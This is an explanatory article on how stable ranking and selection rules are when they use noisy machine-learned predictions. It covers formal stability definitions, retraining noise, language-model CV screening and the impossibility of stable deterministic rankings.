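# Stable decision rules for noisy machine-learned predictions

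## What does it mean for a decision rule to be stable?

The stability of a decision rule is a measure of how much its outcome changes when the predictions it uses change slightly. The question arises wherever an organisation uses a machine-learning model to rank people or things, such as job applicants, search results or advertisements. If an engineer retrains a recruiter's model on the same data with a different random seed, each applicant's score usually changes slightly. A fixed procedure then turns the scores into a ranking. With some procedures, small changes in the scores cause only small changes in the ranking, but with others they can move an applicant from first place to last.

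*Stability and Multigroup Fairness in Ranking with Uncertain Predictions* (Devic, Korolova and colleagues, 2024) defines this idea formally. In its example, an employer ranks students for interviews. A model uses each student's grades, coding ability and work history to predict a probability for each of three labels, from worst to best: irrelevant, suitable and extremely relevant. One student might get 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The model gives probabilities instead of a single label because nobody can observe the true label when the employer decides. It becomes known only after a hired student has spent months or years in the job.

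The prediction matrix, P, has one such row for each of n candidates and one column for each of m labels. A decision rule is a fixed procedure that turns P into an outcome, or into probabilities of outcomes. It uses no other information about the candidates, such as names or résumés. For rankings, the natural output is a rank-probability matrix, an n-by-n table whose entry (i, k) is the probability that candidate i lands in position k. Every row sums to 1 because each candidate lands somewhere, and every column sums to 1 because exactly one candidate takes each position. If a rule always produces one definite ranking, every entry is 0 or 1.

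### Measuring a change

A decision rule is stable if it satisfies a Lipschitz condition, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed constant times the change in its input. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit satisfies this condition with a constant of 1.8, since each change of one degree Celsius is a change of 1.8 degrees Fahrenheit. A pass mark of 50 in an exam does not satisfy it for any constant. If a fail counts as 0 and a pass as 1, scores of 49.9 and 50.1 differ by 0.2 and the results differ by 1, a ratio of 5. Scores of 49.99 and 50.01 give a ratio of 50, and the ratio grows without limit as the two scores approach 50 from opposite sides.

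To apply the idea to tables, one needs a distance between tables. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between all entries, and the sup-norm distance is the largest single one. Suppose the student's row moves from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The entries change by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so the L1 distance is 0.4 and the sup-norm distance is 0.2. Statisticians often compare two distributions by a third quantity, total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. Here the event "suitable or worse" goes from 0.7 to 0.9, a difference of 0.2, and no other event changes by more. Total variation is always half the L1 distance. (It equals the sup-norm distance in this example only because there are so few labels; with four or more the two can differ.)

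### The definition

Devic and colleagues call a decision rule r γ-stable if

‖r(P) − r(P′)‖∞ ≤ γ · ‖P − P′‖₁ for all prediction matrices P and P′,

where the left side is the sup-norm distance between the two rank-probability matrices and the right side is γ times the L1 distance between the two prediction matrices. In words, it is a promise to each candidate: no one's chance of any position moves by more than γ times the total movement in everyone's predictions. The word "everyone's" matters. A ranking is a competition, and a candidate's chances can shift because the model has changed its estimate of somebody else.

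The condition covers every pair of matrices, including pairs that no real model would produce, so it is a worst-case guarantee that applies whether the change came from a new random seed, a different split of the data or a typing error in an application. But n and m stay fixed, so the definition doesn't cover what happens when a new applicant joins the list. Kumabe and Yoshida (2022) make a similar distinction for route-finding algorithms in *Lipschitz Continuous Algorithms for Graph Problems*. They bound the effect of changing travel times on a road network but leave out changes to the network itself, because closing a road can force any sensible algorithm to pick a very different route.

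For example, two candidates, A and B, can each be labeled unqualified or qualified. The model first gives A a 0.60 probability of being qualified and B a 0.50 probability. After retraining, it gives A 0.50 and B 0.55.

| Candidate | Before (unqualified, qualified) | After (unqualified, qualified) | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.10 |

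Each candidate has two labels, so a change in a candidate's probability of being qualified counts twice, and the L1 distance between the two matrices is 0.30. Under a 1-stable rule, neither candidate's chance of first place could change by more than 0.30. Sorting by the probability of being qualified puts A first before retraining and B first afterwards, so every entry of the rank-probability matrix changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and the sup-norm change is 1. This pair of matrices shows that sorting is not γ-stable for any γ below about 3.3. Pairs closer to a tie make the ratio of output change to input change arbitrarily large, so sorting is not γ-stable for any γ.

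The instability comes from the sorting, not the model. In *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems*, Liang, Soloff and colleagues (2025) separate learning the scores from ordering them, and point out that the scores are often stable. If 1,000 people vote and each item's score is its share of the vote, removing one ballot moves the whole set of scores by only about 0.0014 in Euclidean distance. They illustrate the effect of sorting with a vote that flips from 51% to 49% to 49% to 51% when one person drops out. The example is stylised, since one ballot in a large vote cannot shift the shares by two points, but the same mechanism affects A and B. Near a tie, an arbitrarily small change in the scores can reverse the order.

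Devic and colleagues also require anonymity. An anonymous rule treats candidates only by their predictions, so permuting the rows of P permutes the outcome in the same way. If a clerk swaps the files of A and B, their chances of each position must swap too, and everyone else's must stay the same. Two candidates with identical predictions therefore have identical chances of every position, so a rule that breaks ties by order of application is not anonymous. Anonymity and stability do not imply each other. Sorting with random tie-breaking is anonymous but unstable. A rule that ignores the predictions and lists candidates in order of application is perfectly stable, but it is not anonymous.

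### Why the two sides use different norms

The definition measures predictions by the L1 distance and outcomes by the sup-norm distance. Devic and colleagues are open about one reason: the pair suits their main theorem, by which γ = 1 for uncertainty-aware ranking, a rule that draws a label for each candidate from the predicted distribution and sorts by the drawn labels, with ties broken at random. (The idea goes back to Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*.)

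Each norm can also be justified separately. Kumabe and Yoshida use L1 for the inputs of all their algorithms, reasoning that when an input has many separate components, the distance between two inputs should be the sum of the distances at each component. Predictions for thirty applicants are an input of this kind. The sup-norm on outputs suits a single applicant, who wants to know how far her own chance of first place could move and cares little about the total change over the whole table.

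The pairing is nevertheless the most lenient one available. The L1 distance between two tables is never smaller than the sup-norm distance, and the definition uses L1 for the input, where a larger distance allows the output to change more, and the sup-norm for the output. For A and B, the ratio of output change to input change under sorting is 1/0.30, or about 3.3, by this definition. With the sup-norm on both sides it is 1/0.10, or 10. With L1 on both sides it is 4/0.30, or about 13, because all four entries of the output flip.

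Converting a guarantee from one pairing of distances to another is simple but can make the constant much larger. The L1 distance between two tables with n² entries is at most n² times their sup-norm distance, so a γ-stable rule satisfies the L1-to-L1 version with a constant of at most n²γ. Similarly, the L1 distance between two prediction matrices is at most n·m times their sup-norm distance, which gives the sup-to-sup version with a constant of at most n·m·γ. For 30 candidates and three labels, the factors are 900 and 90. Devic and colleagues write that the converted guarantees are the best obtainable for uncertainty-aware ranking, but they do not write out the proof. The n² factor looks too pessimistic, and it is safer to treat it as an upper bound than as the actual increase. Each row of a rank-probability matrix sums to 1, so the L1 distance between two such matrices is at most 2n, or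 60 for 30 candidates.

Because of this leniency, the same γ guarantees less for a long list than for a short one. No probability can change by more than 1, so the guarantee sets no limit once γ times the total movement reaches 1. If retraining shifts each of 30 candidates by a total variation distance of only 0.02, the L1 distance is 30 × 0.04 = 1.2, and 1-stability allows any change in the rule's output. A rule may still behave much better than its guarantee.

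Other papers use different distances. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) studies rules that choose k winners from reviewers' scores, as a research funder does. It uses the L1 distance for both the scores and the selection probabilities, so if one review changes by δ, the candidates' selection probabilities may change by a total of at most L times δ. L and γ therefore bound different quantities, and their values can't be compared directly. The choice of distance can also determine whether any stable rule exists. For route-finding, Kumabe and Yoshida construct randomised algorithms with a bounded constant when the distance between two routes is the travel time on roads they do not share. If the distance is instead the number of such roads, no algorithm that gives the same route in miles as in kilometres has a bounded constant.

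### What the sup-norm leaves out

Because the sup-norm distance is the largest change in any single entry, it can stay small while many entries change together. For example, one candidate's chance of each of the first ten positions, out of 100, might fall from 0.08 to 0.03. The largest change is 0.05, but if the employer interviews ten people, her chance of an interview falls from 0.80 to 0.30. The chance of a place in the top k can change by up to k times the sup-norm distance, so an employer who cares about the shortlist should multiply γ by k. Changes can also spread across people. Goldberg and colleagues describe a lottery in which two of eight proposals win funding. One wins outright, and two others each have a 1/2 chance of the second award. One extra point from a reviewer adds a fourth proposal to the draw, which raises its chance from 0 to 1/3 and lowers the other two from 1/2 to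 1/3 each. The sup-norm distance is 1/3, while the L1 distance is 2/3 because it also counts the two losses of 1/6.

The sup-norm also does not measure how far items move. For any rule that returns a single definite ranking, the sup-norm change is 0 if the ranking stays the same and 1 if it changes at all, whether two neighbours swap places or the whole list is reversed. In *Local Stability of Rankings*, Campbell and Moskovitch (2026) make the same objection to an older measure of ranking stability, which concerns changes to the scoring formula. They propose testing whether an item moves by more than a chosen number of positions. In their invented table of computer science departments, the top university would drop to third place with four fewer publications in one field, but to fourth only with 17 fewer. A measure that counts every change of place alike does not show that the top three are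 close together and the fourth is far behind.

Statisticians have long had measures that do take distance into account, and *The General Stability of Ranking* (Chen and Jagadish, 2026) builds on two of them. Kendall's tau distance counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite order. Spearman's footrule adds up how many positions each item has moved. The table below shows both measures and the norms for three changes to a list of 100 items.

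| Change in a list of 100 | Sup-norm | L1 | Kendall's tau | Footrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours trade places | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| The last item moves to the top, the rest shift down one | 1 | 200 | 99 | 198 |
| The order reverses completely | 1 | 200 | 4,950 | 5,000 |

Switching to L1 would separate the swap from the other two changes, but it would give the same value, 200, to a list in which 99 items slipped by one place and to a list that was completely reversed. The entries in the table also don't depend on where in the list the change occurs. Chen and Jagadish recommend weighted versions for people who think a swap at ranks 1 and 2 matters more than one at ranks 99 and 100.

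The matrix also omits the actual ranking, because it holds only the probability of each position. A rule that ranks A and B by a coin toss has the same rank-probability matrix before and after retraining, so its sup-norm change is 0. But if the employer tosses again after retraining, the order will still reverse half the time. Devic and colleagues assume that candidates care only about their probabilities of each position, and γ-stability protects only those probabilities. An applicant who saw herself ranked first on Monday and second on Tuesday may also care about her actual position.

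### Slack, and rules that ignore the predictions

Some rules come close to the definition without meeting it. For these Devic and colleagues define (γ, α)-approximate stability, which adds a fixed allowance α to the bound:

‖r(P) − r(P′)‖∞ ≤ γ · ‖P − P′‖₁ + α.

With γ = 1 and α = 0.2, the retraining could change A's or B's chance of first place by up to 0.50 instead of 0.30. Adding α differs from raising γ because α stays the same as two prediction matrices get closer, while γ times their distance shrinks to zero. The relaxed condition therefore allows jumps of up to α between almost identical predictions. Setting α = 0 gives back γ-stability. At α = 1 every rule satisfies the condition, and sorting satisfies it only at that value. The useful values are in between, and they suit an organisation that is willing to sort some of the time and randomise the rest.

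Neither version of the definition requires the ranking to be good. A rule that ignores P and gives every candidate a 1/n chance of every position has a sup-norm change of 0 for any pair of matrices, so it is γ-stable for every γ. It is also anonymous. Any Lipschitz condition of this kind has the same loophole. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) required a classifier to give similar people similar distributions over outcomes, and noted that giving everybody the same distribution always satisfies this. They therefore treated the condition as a constraint and looked for the classifier with the smallest expected loss among those that satisfy it. Goldberg and colleagues take the same approach. In their setting, a uniform lottery over all candidates is perfectly smooth, while picking the k highest scorers gives the most value but is not smooth at all, and they look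 for good rules between these two.

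## How much do predictions change when a model is retrained, and why does it matter?

Retraining a model on the same data often leaves its accuracy almost unchanged but changes its predictions about some individuals. This matters to a recruiter who sorts candidates by score, because a change near the cut-off can alter who is selected. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, the changes were often large enough to matter, though their size depended heavily on the task and on what varied between the runs.

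### Where the noise comes from

A neural network learns by adjusting its many numerical weights in small steps that reduce its errors on the training examples. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) lists several points where chance enters this process. Before training, an engineer randomly divides the data into a part for training and a part for testing, so two runs may learn from different examples. The weights need random starting values because units that start identical would receive identical adjustments and never learn different things. The network then takes the examples in small batches, in an order that the software reshuffles on every pass, and each batch adjusts the weights slightly differently. Some methods add more randomness on purpose. Dropout, for example, switches off a random selection of units at each step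 to keep the network from relying too much on any of them.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. On three tabular datasets, varying the starting weights caused the most disagreement about individual cases, about as much as varying every source at once. On two image datasets, the sources differed much less in how much disagreement they caused.

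Ganesh and colleagues had earlier found that the order of the data mattered most. They measured the gap in error rates between men and women, with 50 runs for each condition. The gap varied widely when only the order changed, and barely at all when only the starting weights did. Both results can be right, because two models can have the same gap while misclassifying different people. But an engineer can't assume that fixing one source of randomness will remove most of the noise.

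A model's scores can also vary after training is over. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions and the precision of each product. Both can vary with the chip and the software, so the same trained model can give slightly different scores on two machines.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Two models with the same accuracy can make their mistakes on different people. With two possible labels, they disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong, so if each errs on 10% of cases, they can disagree on anywhere from none to 20% of cases. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) illustrates the extreme with two models that are both 60% accurate but agree on only 20% of cases. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when models of nearly equal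 performance give conflicting predictions for the same individual.

Predictions change when a model is retrained because training data rarely single out one best model. The set of models that perform within a small tolerance of the best is called the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film about four conflicting accounts of a murder. A candidate who resembles many people in the training data, all with the same label, will probably get that label from almost every model in the set. For a candidate with an unusual combination of traits, the data constrain the label less, so it can depend on which model the training run happened to produce.

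An early study, *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023), measured how much predictions about individual people change when a model is retrained. The researchers trained 100 models on different subsamples of COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether offenders will reoffend. All 100 agreed about one person in the test data and split almost evenly over another. The researchers defined self-consistency as the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a person. It is 1 when all models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. With another type of model, about half of the COMPAS cases scored below 0.7, which corresponds to a split of roughly 82 to 18. Nearly a quarter scored close to 0.5, and for those cases choosing one model is much like tossing a coin. These figures probably overstate the effect of changing only the random seed,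 because each model learned from a different sample of the data, which usually changes predictions more than a new seed does.

Models can agree on a prediction and all be wrong, so high self-consistency does not mean that the prediction is right. This matters for organisations that use disagreement to decide which cases a person should review. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, distinguish two errors in such a system: it can send a correct prediction to an expert, which wastes the expert's time, or accept a wrong one without review. In their experiments, checking a group of models instead of one substantially reduced the number of wrong predictions accepted, but sent moderately more cases to the experts.

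### How large are the differences?

Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, with five random seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85% with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, yet two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions on average. The average difference was about 2% on SST2, which asks whether a film review is positive, and about 32% on COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. But accuracy on COPA also varied a great deal, with some runs worse than others, so BoolQ is better evidence that predictions for individual cases can change even when accuracy is stable.

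Much larger figures in this literature often measure disagreement across many models rather than between two. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, Apicella and colleagues report that models of similar accuracy disagreed about up to roughly 50% of the test pictures. That figure counts a picture if any two models in a pool of up to 100 disagree about it, so adding models can't lower it. Each model was about 86% accurate, and two models can't disagree unless at least one is wrong, so a typical pair could disagree on at most about 28% of the pictures. The pairwise figure is relevant to an employer who retrains once, while the pool figure is relevant to how many people could have had a different result.

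*Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (Williams and Schuler, 2026) defines a formal condition for how much predictions can differ between two random seeds. A training method is seed-stable if, for every case in a test set, two seeds give predictions that differ by ε or more with probability at most δ. Unlike γ-stability, which applies to the rule that uses the predictions, this condition applies to the model. More training data should normally make a method more seed-stable, but the rate is usually unknown.

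Differences in arithmetic alone have much smaller effects. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the weights, records and cut-offs fixed and changed only how the computer ran the model. They used an open language model with 4 billion parameters to make 204,204 yes-or-no decisions about income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. Standard 32-bit arithmetic gave the same decisions as a more precise 64-bit reference on all three processors tested. TF32, a faster format that some software uses by default, rounds the numbers going into each multiplication. It changed 41 decisions on one processor and 39 on another, or about one in 5,000. Only about 22 of the changed decisions were the same on both processors, so the hardware partly determined whose result changed.

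Cheaper number formats had a larger effect. With FP8, which uses eight-bit numbers, up to 4.1% of the same model's decisions changed on one task. When a larger model classified people as employed or not, it selected 54% of them under FP8 instead of 45%. Engineers choose FP8 deliberately to save money, so these changes aren't noise in the same sense as those from a new seed. But the engineers don't intend to change who gets selected, and may not notice that they have.

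### When a language model reads the CVs

Some employers now ask a general-purpose language model to score applications. Even without retraining, such a model can give different answers to the same input, because it picks its words partly at random. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) scored 572 CVs for 11 jobs in seven identical runs. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and two "decision models", JEV and Laya, which return probabilities for fixed options instead of writing text. For each job, they took the five candidates with the best average scores and counted how many missed the top five in each run.

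| Model | Standard deviation of score (0–100) | Standard deviation of rank | "Fit" or "not fit" label differs from the usual one | Top-five candidates who miss the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.11 | 4.46 | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.43 | 1.95 | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| JEV | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With GPT-6.1 Sol, a typical score moved by less than 1.5 points out of 100, but nearly one in five of the best candidates missed the shortlist in a given run. Ties at the cut-off, which were common because these models used coarse scores, explain part of this. The last two columns also have different denominators, since the labels cover all 572 CVs and the shortlists only 55 places. If we count both the candidates who drop out and those who replace them, the shortlist result changes for about 3.5% of all candidates with Sol and 5.7% with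 Luna. For Luna, that is almost the same as the share of labels that change. The noise affects few applicants overall, but a much larger share of those close to an interview.

A model can be perfectly repeatable and still be highly sensitive to details that should make little difference. Laya gave identical results every time, but adding a single line to a CV, such as a name, pushed between 12% and 24% of its shortlisted candidates out of the top five. It was also barely better than chance at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones.

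Switching to a different model is a bigger change than rerunning the same one. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models reached different final judgments on 39% of résumés. The models differed because they apply different standards, not because of training noise, but an applicant has no more control over an employer's change of supplier than over a random seed.

### Why noise makes an outcome arbitrary

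Devic and colleagues base their case for stability on this kind of noise. They argue that a random seed has no connection with the candidate, so a difference between her scores under two seeds carries no information about how well she would do the job. If she gets an interview under one seed but not the other, the result is therefore arbitrary for her.

The first step is strongest for seeds and hardware and weaker for changes in the training data, since a model that has seen more examples may have learned something relevant about her. Fixing the seed makes the result repeatable but doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still had to choose the seed. Many engineers use 42. Zhou and colleagues tested a common belief that it works better than other seeds, and found no seed that was best across tasks.

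The stable rules that Devic and colleagues recommend are also arbitrary in that they draw lots, but the employer sets the odds openly and can make them reflect the predictions. Sorting the scores from a single training run is a kind of lottery too, with odds that depend on how noisy the training happened to be and that nobody has worked out. Sorting by one run's scores is also easier to abuse. Williams and Schuler describe a statistician who finds that a drug has no effect, reruns the same analysis with a new seed, gets a significant result and submits that one. A manager who dislikes a shortlist could do the same unless someone keeps a record of every run, whereas a second draw in an openly run lottery would at least be visible.

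The argument also assumes that the outcome follows the score, which may not hold when people make the final decision. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two similarly accurate models, one trained on a single year of past admissions and the other on two. The models placed 73% of applicants in different tenths of the score range, and the average difference across all applicants was 1.5 tenths. For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, too small an effect to distinguish from zero.

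So careful human review can keep noise in the scores from affecting the outcome. But the officers read whole applications and used no score cut-off, so the result is weak evidence about an employer who reads only the top 20 files on a sorted list. The experiment also cannot rule out a modest effect. The standard error was 0.33 percentage points, so the effect could be about one point, which is a quarter of these applicants' roughly 4% chance of admission.

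### If two candidates are nearly tied, who loses?

An employer might answer that these changes barely lower the quality of the candidates it selects. Suppose that retraining changes each candidate's predicted value by at most ε. If two candidates switch order, their predicted values under the first model differed by at most 2ε. By that model's estimates, the employer therefore loses at most 2ε by choosing the lower-ranked candidate instead of the higher-ranked one. With k places to fill, the total loss is at most 2kε. In the earlier example, the probability of being qualified, averaged over the two runs, is 0.55 for A and 0.525 for B, so interviewing B instead of A reduces the expected number of qualified interviewees by 0.025.

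Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Allocation Multiplicity* that there are over 3.2 million ways to choose 10 hires from 25 qualified applicants. If all qualified applicants are worth the same to the employer, these selections are all equally good. Similarly, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (2023) reports that repeated training runs can differ substantially in accuracy on a particular test set but differ little in accuracy on the wider population it represents. An employer therefore has little reason to prefer one run to another.

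This seems right as a claim about the employer's interests. But Devic and colleagues go too far when they write that a ranking can't be very meaningful if tiny amounts of noise can change it a lot. Such a ranking may still put strong candidates above weak ones every time and be unreliable only among candidates who are nearly tied.

But this objection leaves out A's loss. When B replaces A, the employer loses almost nothing, while A goes from a certain interview to none. The employer's small loss doesn't answer A's complaint. It makes the complaint harder to dismiss, because the employer would also lose little by giving two nearly tied candidates similar chances.

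This reply is also limited, because the noise moves an interview from A to B without reducing the total number. A can only complain that she lost something important for no reason that applies to her, and not everyone accepts that this makes the decision arbitrary. Jain and colleagues adopt a definition from Creel and Hellman under which a model is arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision maker's purposes. No model in the Rashomon set is arbitrary under that definition. They still think that relying on one model can be unfair, for example when its use at scale repeatedly shuts out the same people.

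The disagreement is partly about the word, but it also affects how widely the argument applies. The argument is strongest for jobs, loans and medical care, where a person has a lot at stake and can reasonably ask for an explanation. It is much weaker for search results or advertisements, where swapping two nearly equal items usually does little harm.

### Decisions that need a sharp line

Another objection is that some decisions ought to have sharp cut-offs, which γ-stability rules out. A voting age of 18 treats people born a day apart differently, but few people would prefer a rule that gave 17-year-olds some chance of being allowed to vote. A sharp cut-off is easy to announce, lets people know whether they qualify and leaves officials little room for favouritism.

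The objection holds when the cutoff depends on something people can measure with almost no error, such as a date of birth or years of service, which retraining a model doesn't change. It also holds when the consequences change sharply at the cutoff, as with the load limit of a lift.

The argument for a fixed cut-off is much less convincing when the cut-off depends on a model's estimate. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compared language models' 0-to-100 scores for résumés with the same models' yes-or-no shortlisting decisions. The cut-off that best matched those decisions ranged from 53 for one model to 73 for another. A policy of interviewing everyone who scores at least 60 can therefore set a different standard each time the employer changes the model.

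Even then, a sharp cut-off does little harm if few people are close to it. Zhang and Chu note that an error can change a decision only if it is at least as large as the score's distance from the cut-off. An employer can estimate how many people are that close by retraining the model a few times, seeing how far scores usually move, and counting the applicants within that distance of the cut-off. If there are three in a thousand, a person can review them, but if there are two hundred, the cut-off is separating many people whom the model can't reliably tell apart.

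Employers also have to choose between a fixed passing score and a fixed number of places. With a fixed passing score, an applicant's result doesn't depend on the other applicants, but the number who pass can change, as it did when the share selected under FP8 rose from 45% to 54%. With a fixed number of places, applicants compete with each other, as in a ranking.

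## Why can no fixed ranking be stable?

Sorting by score is unstable because a tiny change can reverse two nearly tied candidates. Devic and colleagues proved that every deterministic rule whose ranking depends on the predictions is also unstable, even if it rounds the scores first or compares candidates on several labels at once. They call a rule deterministic if it always returns one definite ranking, so that every entry of its rank-probability matrix is 0 or 1. A deterministic rule that is γ-stable for some γ must be constant, meaning that it returns the same ranking whatever the predictions are. Listing candidates alphabetically or in order of application is a constant rule.

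### The proof

A γ-stable rule is continuous, because the difference between its outputs must shrink to zero as the two prediction matrices get closer. The set of prediction matrices is also connected, which means roughly that it is all in one piece. Every point on the straight line between any two prediction matrices P and P′ is a weighted average of the two, so its entries are still at least 0 and its rows still sum to 1, which makes it a valid prediction matrix.

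A deterministic rule, by contrast, outputs a table of zeros and ones. Two different tables differ by 1 in at least one entry, and the rule has no outputs in between. A continuous deterministic rule can't jump from one table to another, so it gives the same table for every input in a connected set.

Suppose a deterministic rule is 100-stable. In the earlier example, retraining moved the predictions for A and B by an L1 distance of 0.30. If we divide that change into 31 equal steps of about 0.0097 each, 100-stability allows an entry of the output to change by at most 0.97 on each step. But entries can change only by 0 or 1, so none changes at any step, and the ranking is the same after all 31 steps. The same argument works for a larger γ with more steps, such as 300,001 for γ = 1,000,000.

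Devic and colleagues also follow the line from P to P′ to find the point where the ranking changes. Their proof has some slips, such as comparing two matrices instead of their rankings, but the result is correct.

Adding slack doesn't help much. Under (γ, α)-approximate stability with α = 0.9, we can choose steps short enough that the γ term contributes less than 0.1. Each step then changes the output by less than 1, which for a deterministic rule again means not at all. A deterministic rule that uses the predictions therefore needs α = 1, and at that value every rule satisfies the condition.

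### The failure in numbers

The theorem guarantees a jump somewhere, and for sorting the jump is easy to find. Devic and colleagues use a standard example with two candidates and two labels. One candidate has a 1/2 − ε probability of being qualified and the other has 1/2 + ε. Swapping these probabilities changes all four entries of the prediction matrix by 2ε, so the L1 distance is 8ε. The sorted order reverses, so the output changes by 1.

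| ε | L1 distance between predictions | Change in output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 1 | 12.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 1 | 125 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 1 | 1,250 |

The ratio is 1/(8ε), which has no upper limit. Whatever γ somebody proposes, any ε below 1/(8γ) refutes it.

Jumps like this also happen with real models. Devic and colleagues trained 15 pairs of neural networks to predict whether people in US census data had a job, and another 15 pairs to predict whether students would drop out. The two networks in a pair had the same starting weights and differed only in the randomness of training. For each pair, the researchers drew ten random groups of 30 people and sorted each group by both networks' predictions. The average sup-norm change was 0.947 on the census data and 0.680 on the student data. A sorted list can change only by 0 or 1, so these averages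 mean that the order changed in 142 of 150 comparisons on the census data and 102 of 150 on the student data.

### Does a swap in the middle matter?

Those figures may be less alarming than they sound, because 30 people form 435 pairs and reversing just one pair makes the sup-norm change equal to 1. The sup-norm gives a swap of 17th and 18th place the same weight as a swap of first and last, so the figures don't show how far anyone moved. This is a fair objection to the definition, and so to the theorem.

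Measures of displacement distinguish small changes in a ranking from large ones. In a list of 100 items, the Kendall tau distance between the old and new rankings is 1 if the 17th and 18th items swap places, and 197 if the first and last do.

Sorting by score displaces candidates only slightly when few scores are close together. If retraining moves each score by at most ε, only candidates within 2ε of each other can change order, so a candidate with three rivals that close can move by at most three places. The first and last candidates can swap only if all 100 scores lie within 2ε of each other, which would mean the model had hardly distinguished between the candidates.

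But the theorem still holds if we switch to displacement. The smallest possible change to a ranking is a whole swap, with a tau distance of 1, so the proof works as before. Near a typical tie, sorting still jumps, but by one place instead of 99.

Whether a shift of one place matters depends on what the list is for. If the employer interviews the top 17 people, swapping 17th and 18th changes who gets an interview, while swapping first and 16th does not. Yet the second swap would score far worse on a displacement measure. The objection is therefore convincing for a page of search results, where people browse, but weak for a list with a cut-off.

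### Identical candidates

A deterministic rule can't be anonymous either. An anonymous rule gives two candidates with identical predictions equal chances at each position, but a deterministic rule has to put one of them ahead of the other. This proof doesn't involve small changes to the predictions.

This conflict is narrower than the one with stability, because it arises only when two rows are identical, not whenever two scores are equal. Suppose an employer assigns the three labels 1, 2 and 3 points. A candidate with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an expected score of 2.1, and so does one with 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A deterministic rule can break this tie anonymously, for example by preferring the candidate with the higher chance of the top label. If the rows are identical, the rule has to use information other than the probabilities, such as alphabetical order or the time of application.

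Identical rows are rare when probabilities are finely graded, but much more common when a model gives coarse scores, as the language models that Ul Haq and colleagues used to score CVs did. Tossing a coin between identical candidates restores anonymity but not stability, because the slightest change in the predictions that breaks the tie raises one candidate's chance of being ahead from 1/2 to 1.

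### When the theorem does not apply

Devic and colleagues point out that the theorem holds even if a model can't produce every prediction matrix, as long as the set of matrices it can produce is path-connected. This means that a continuous path inside the set joins any two points. For example, a model might never give anyone more than a 95% chance of being qualified. The set of its possible predictions is smaller but still path-connected, so a stable deterministic rule must still be constant.

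The theorem stops applying when the possible predictions fall into separate pieces, for example when they lie on a coarse grid. Suppose there are two labels and probabilities come only in whole percentages. The smallest possible change moves 0.01 from one label to the other, an L1 distance of 0.02. No output can change by more than 1, so every rule is 50-stable, including sorting. The guarantee is empty, because it allows any change in the ranking whenever the predictions change at all. For the grid to make sorting 1-stable, the only possible probabilities would have to be 0, 0.5 and 1.

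The predictions themselves must also lie on the grid, as they do when human reviewers award whole marks. If a model produces finer probabilities and the employer's software rounds them, the rounding is part of the decision rule, and the jumps move to the rounding boundaries. For example, 0.5449 rounds to 0.54, but 0.5451 rounds to 0.55.

A guaranteed gap between scores has a similar effect. Suppose any two candidates' probabilities of being qualified always differ by at least g. Reversing their order requires the two probabilities to move by at least 2g in total, which is an L1 distance of 4g when there are two labels. Sorting is then 1/(4g)-stable, so a gap of 0.05 makes it 5-stable. But probabilities only run from 0 to 1, so a long list can't have large gaps. A stability constant of 1 requires a gap of 0.25, which allows at most five candidates. Among 1,000 applicants, at least two must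 be within about 0.001 of each other.

Much of ranking theory nevertheless assumes a minimum gap. Liang and colleagues object that real data often violate this assumption, citing Netflix, where many top-rated films have nearly identical average ratings.

A particular list can still have large gaps between the scores that decide the outcome. If one applicant leads by 0.3 and retraining never moves a score by more than 0.1, sorting will put her first every time. The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible predictions, so it does not show that any given employer's ranking is unstable.

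### Choosing the single best option

The same argument applies to any deterministic rule that picks one option from a finite list according to a learned score. If the scores can vary continuously and the options are separate, the choice either never changes or changes abruptly. Image classifiers, for instance, usually compute a probability for each label and report the label with the highest one. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, show that such a classifier can be extremely unstable even if its probabilities hardly move when somebody removes one training example. (Their remedy is to report several labels when the leading ones are close.)

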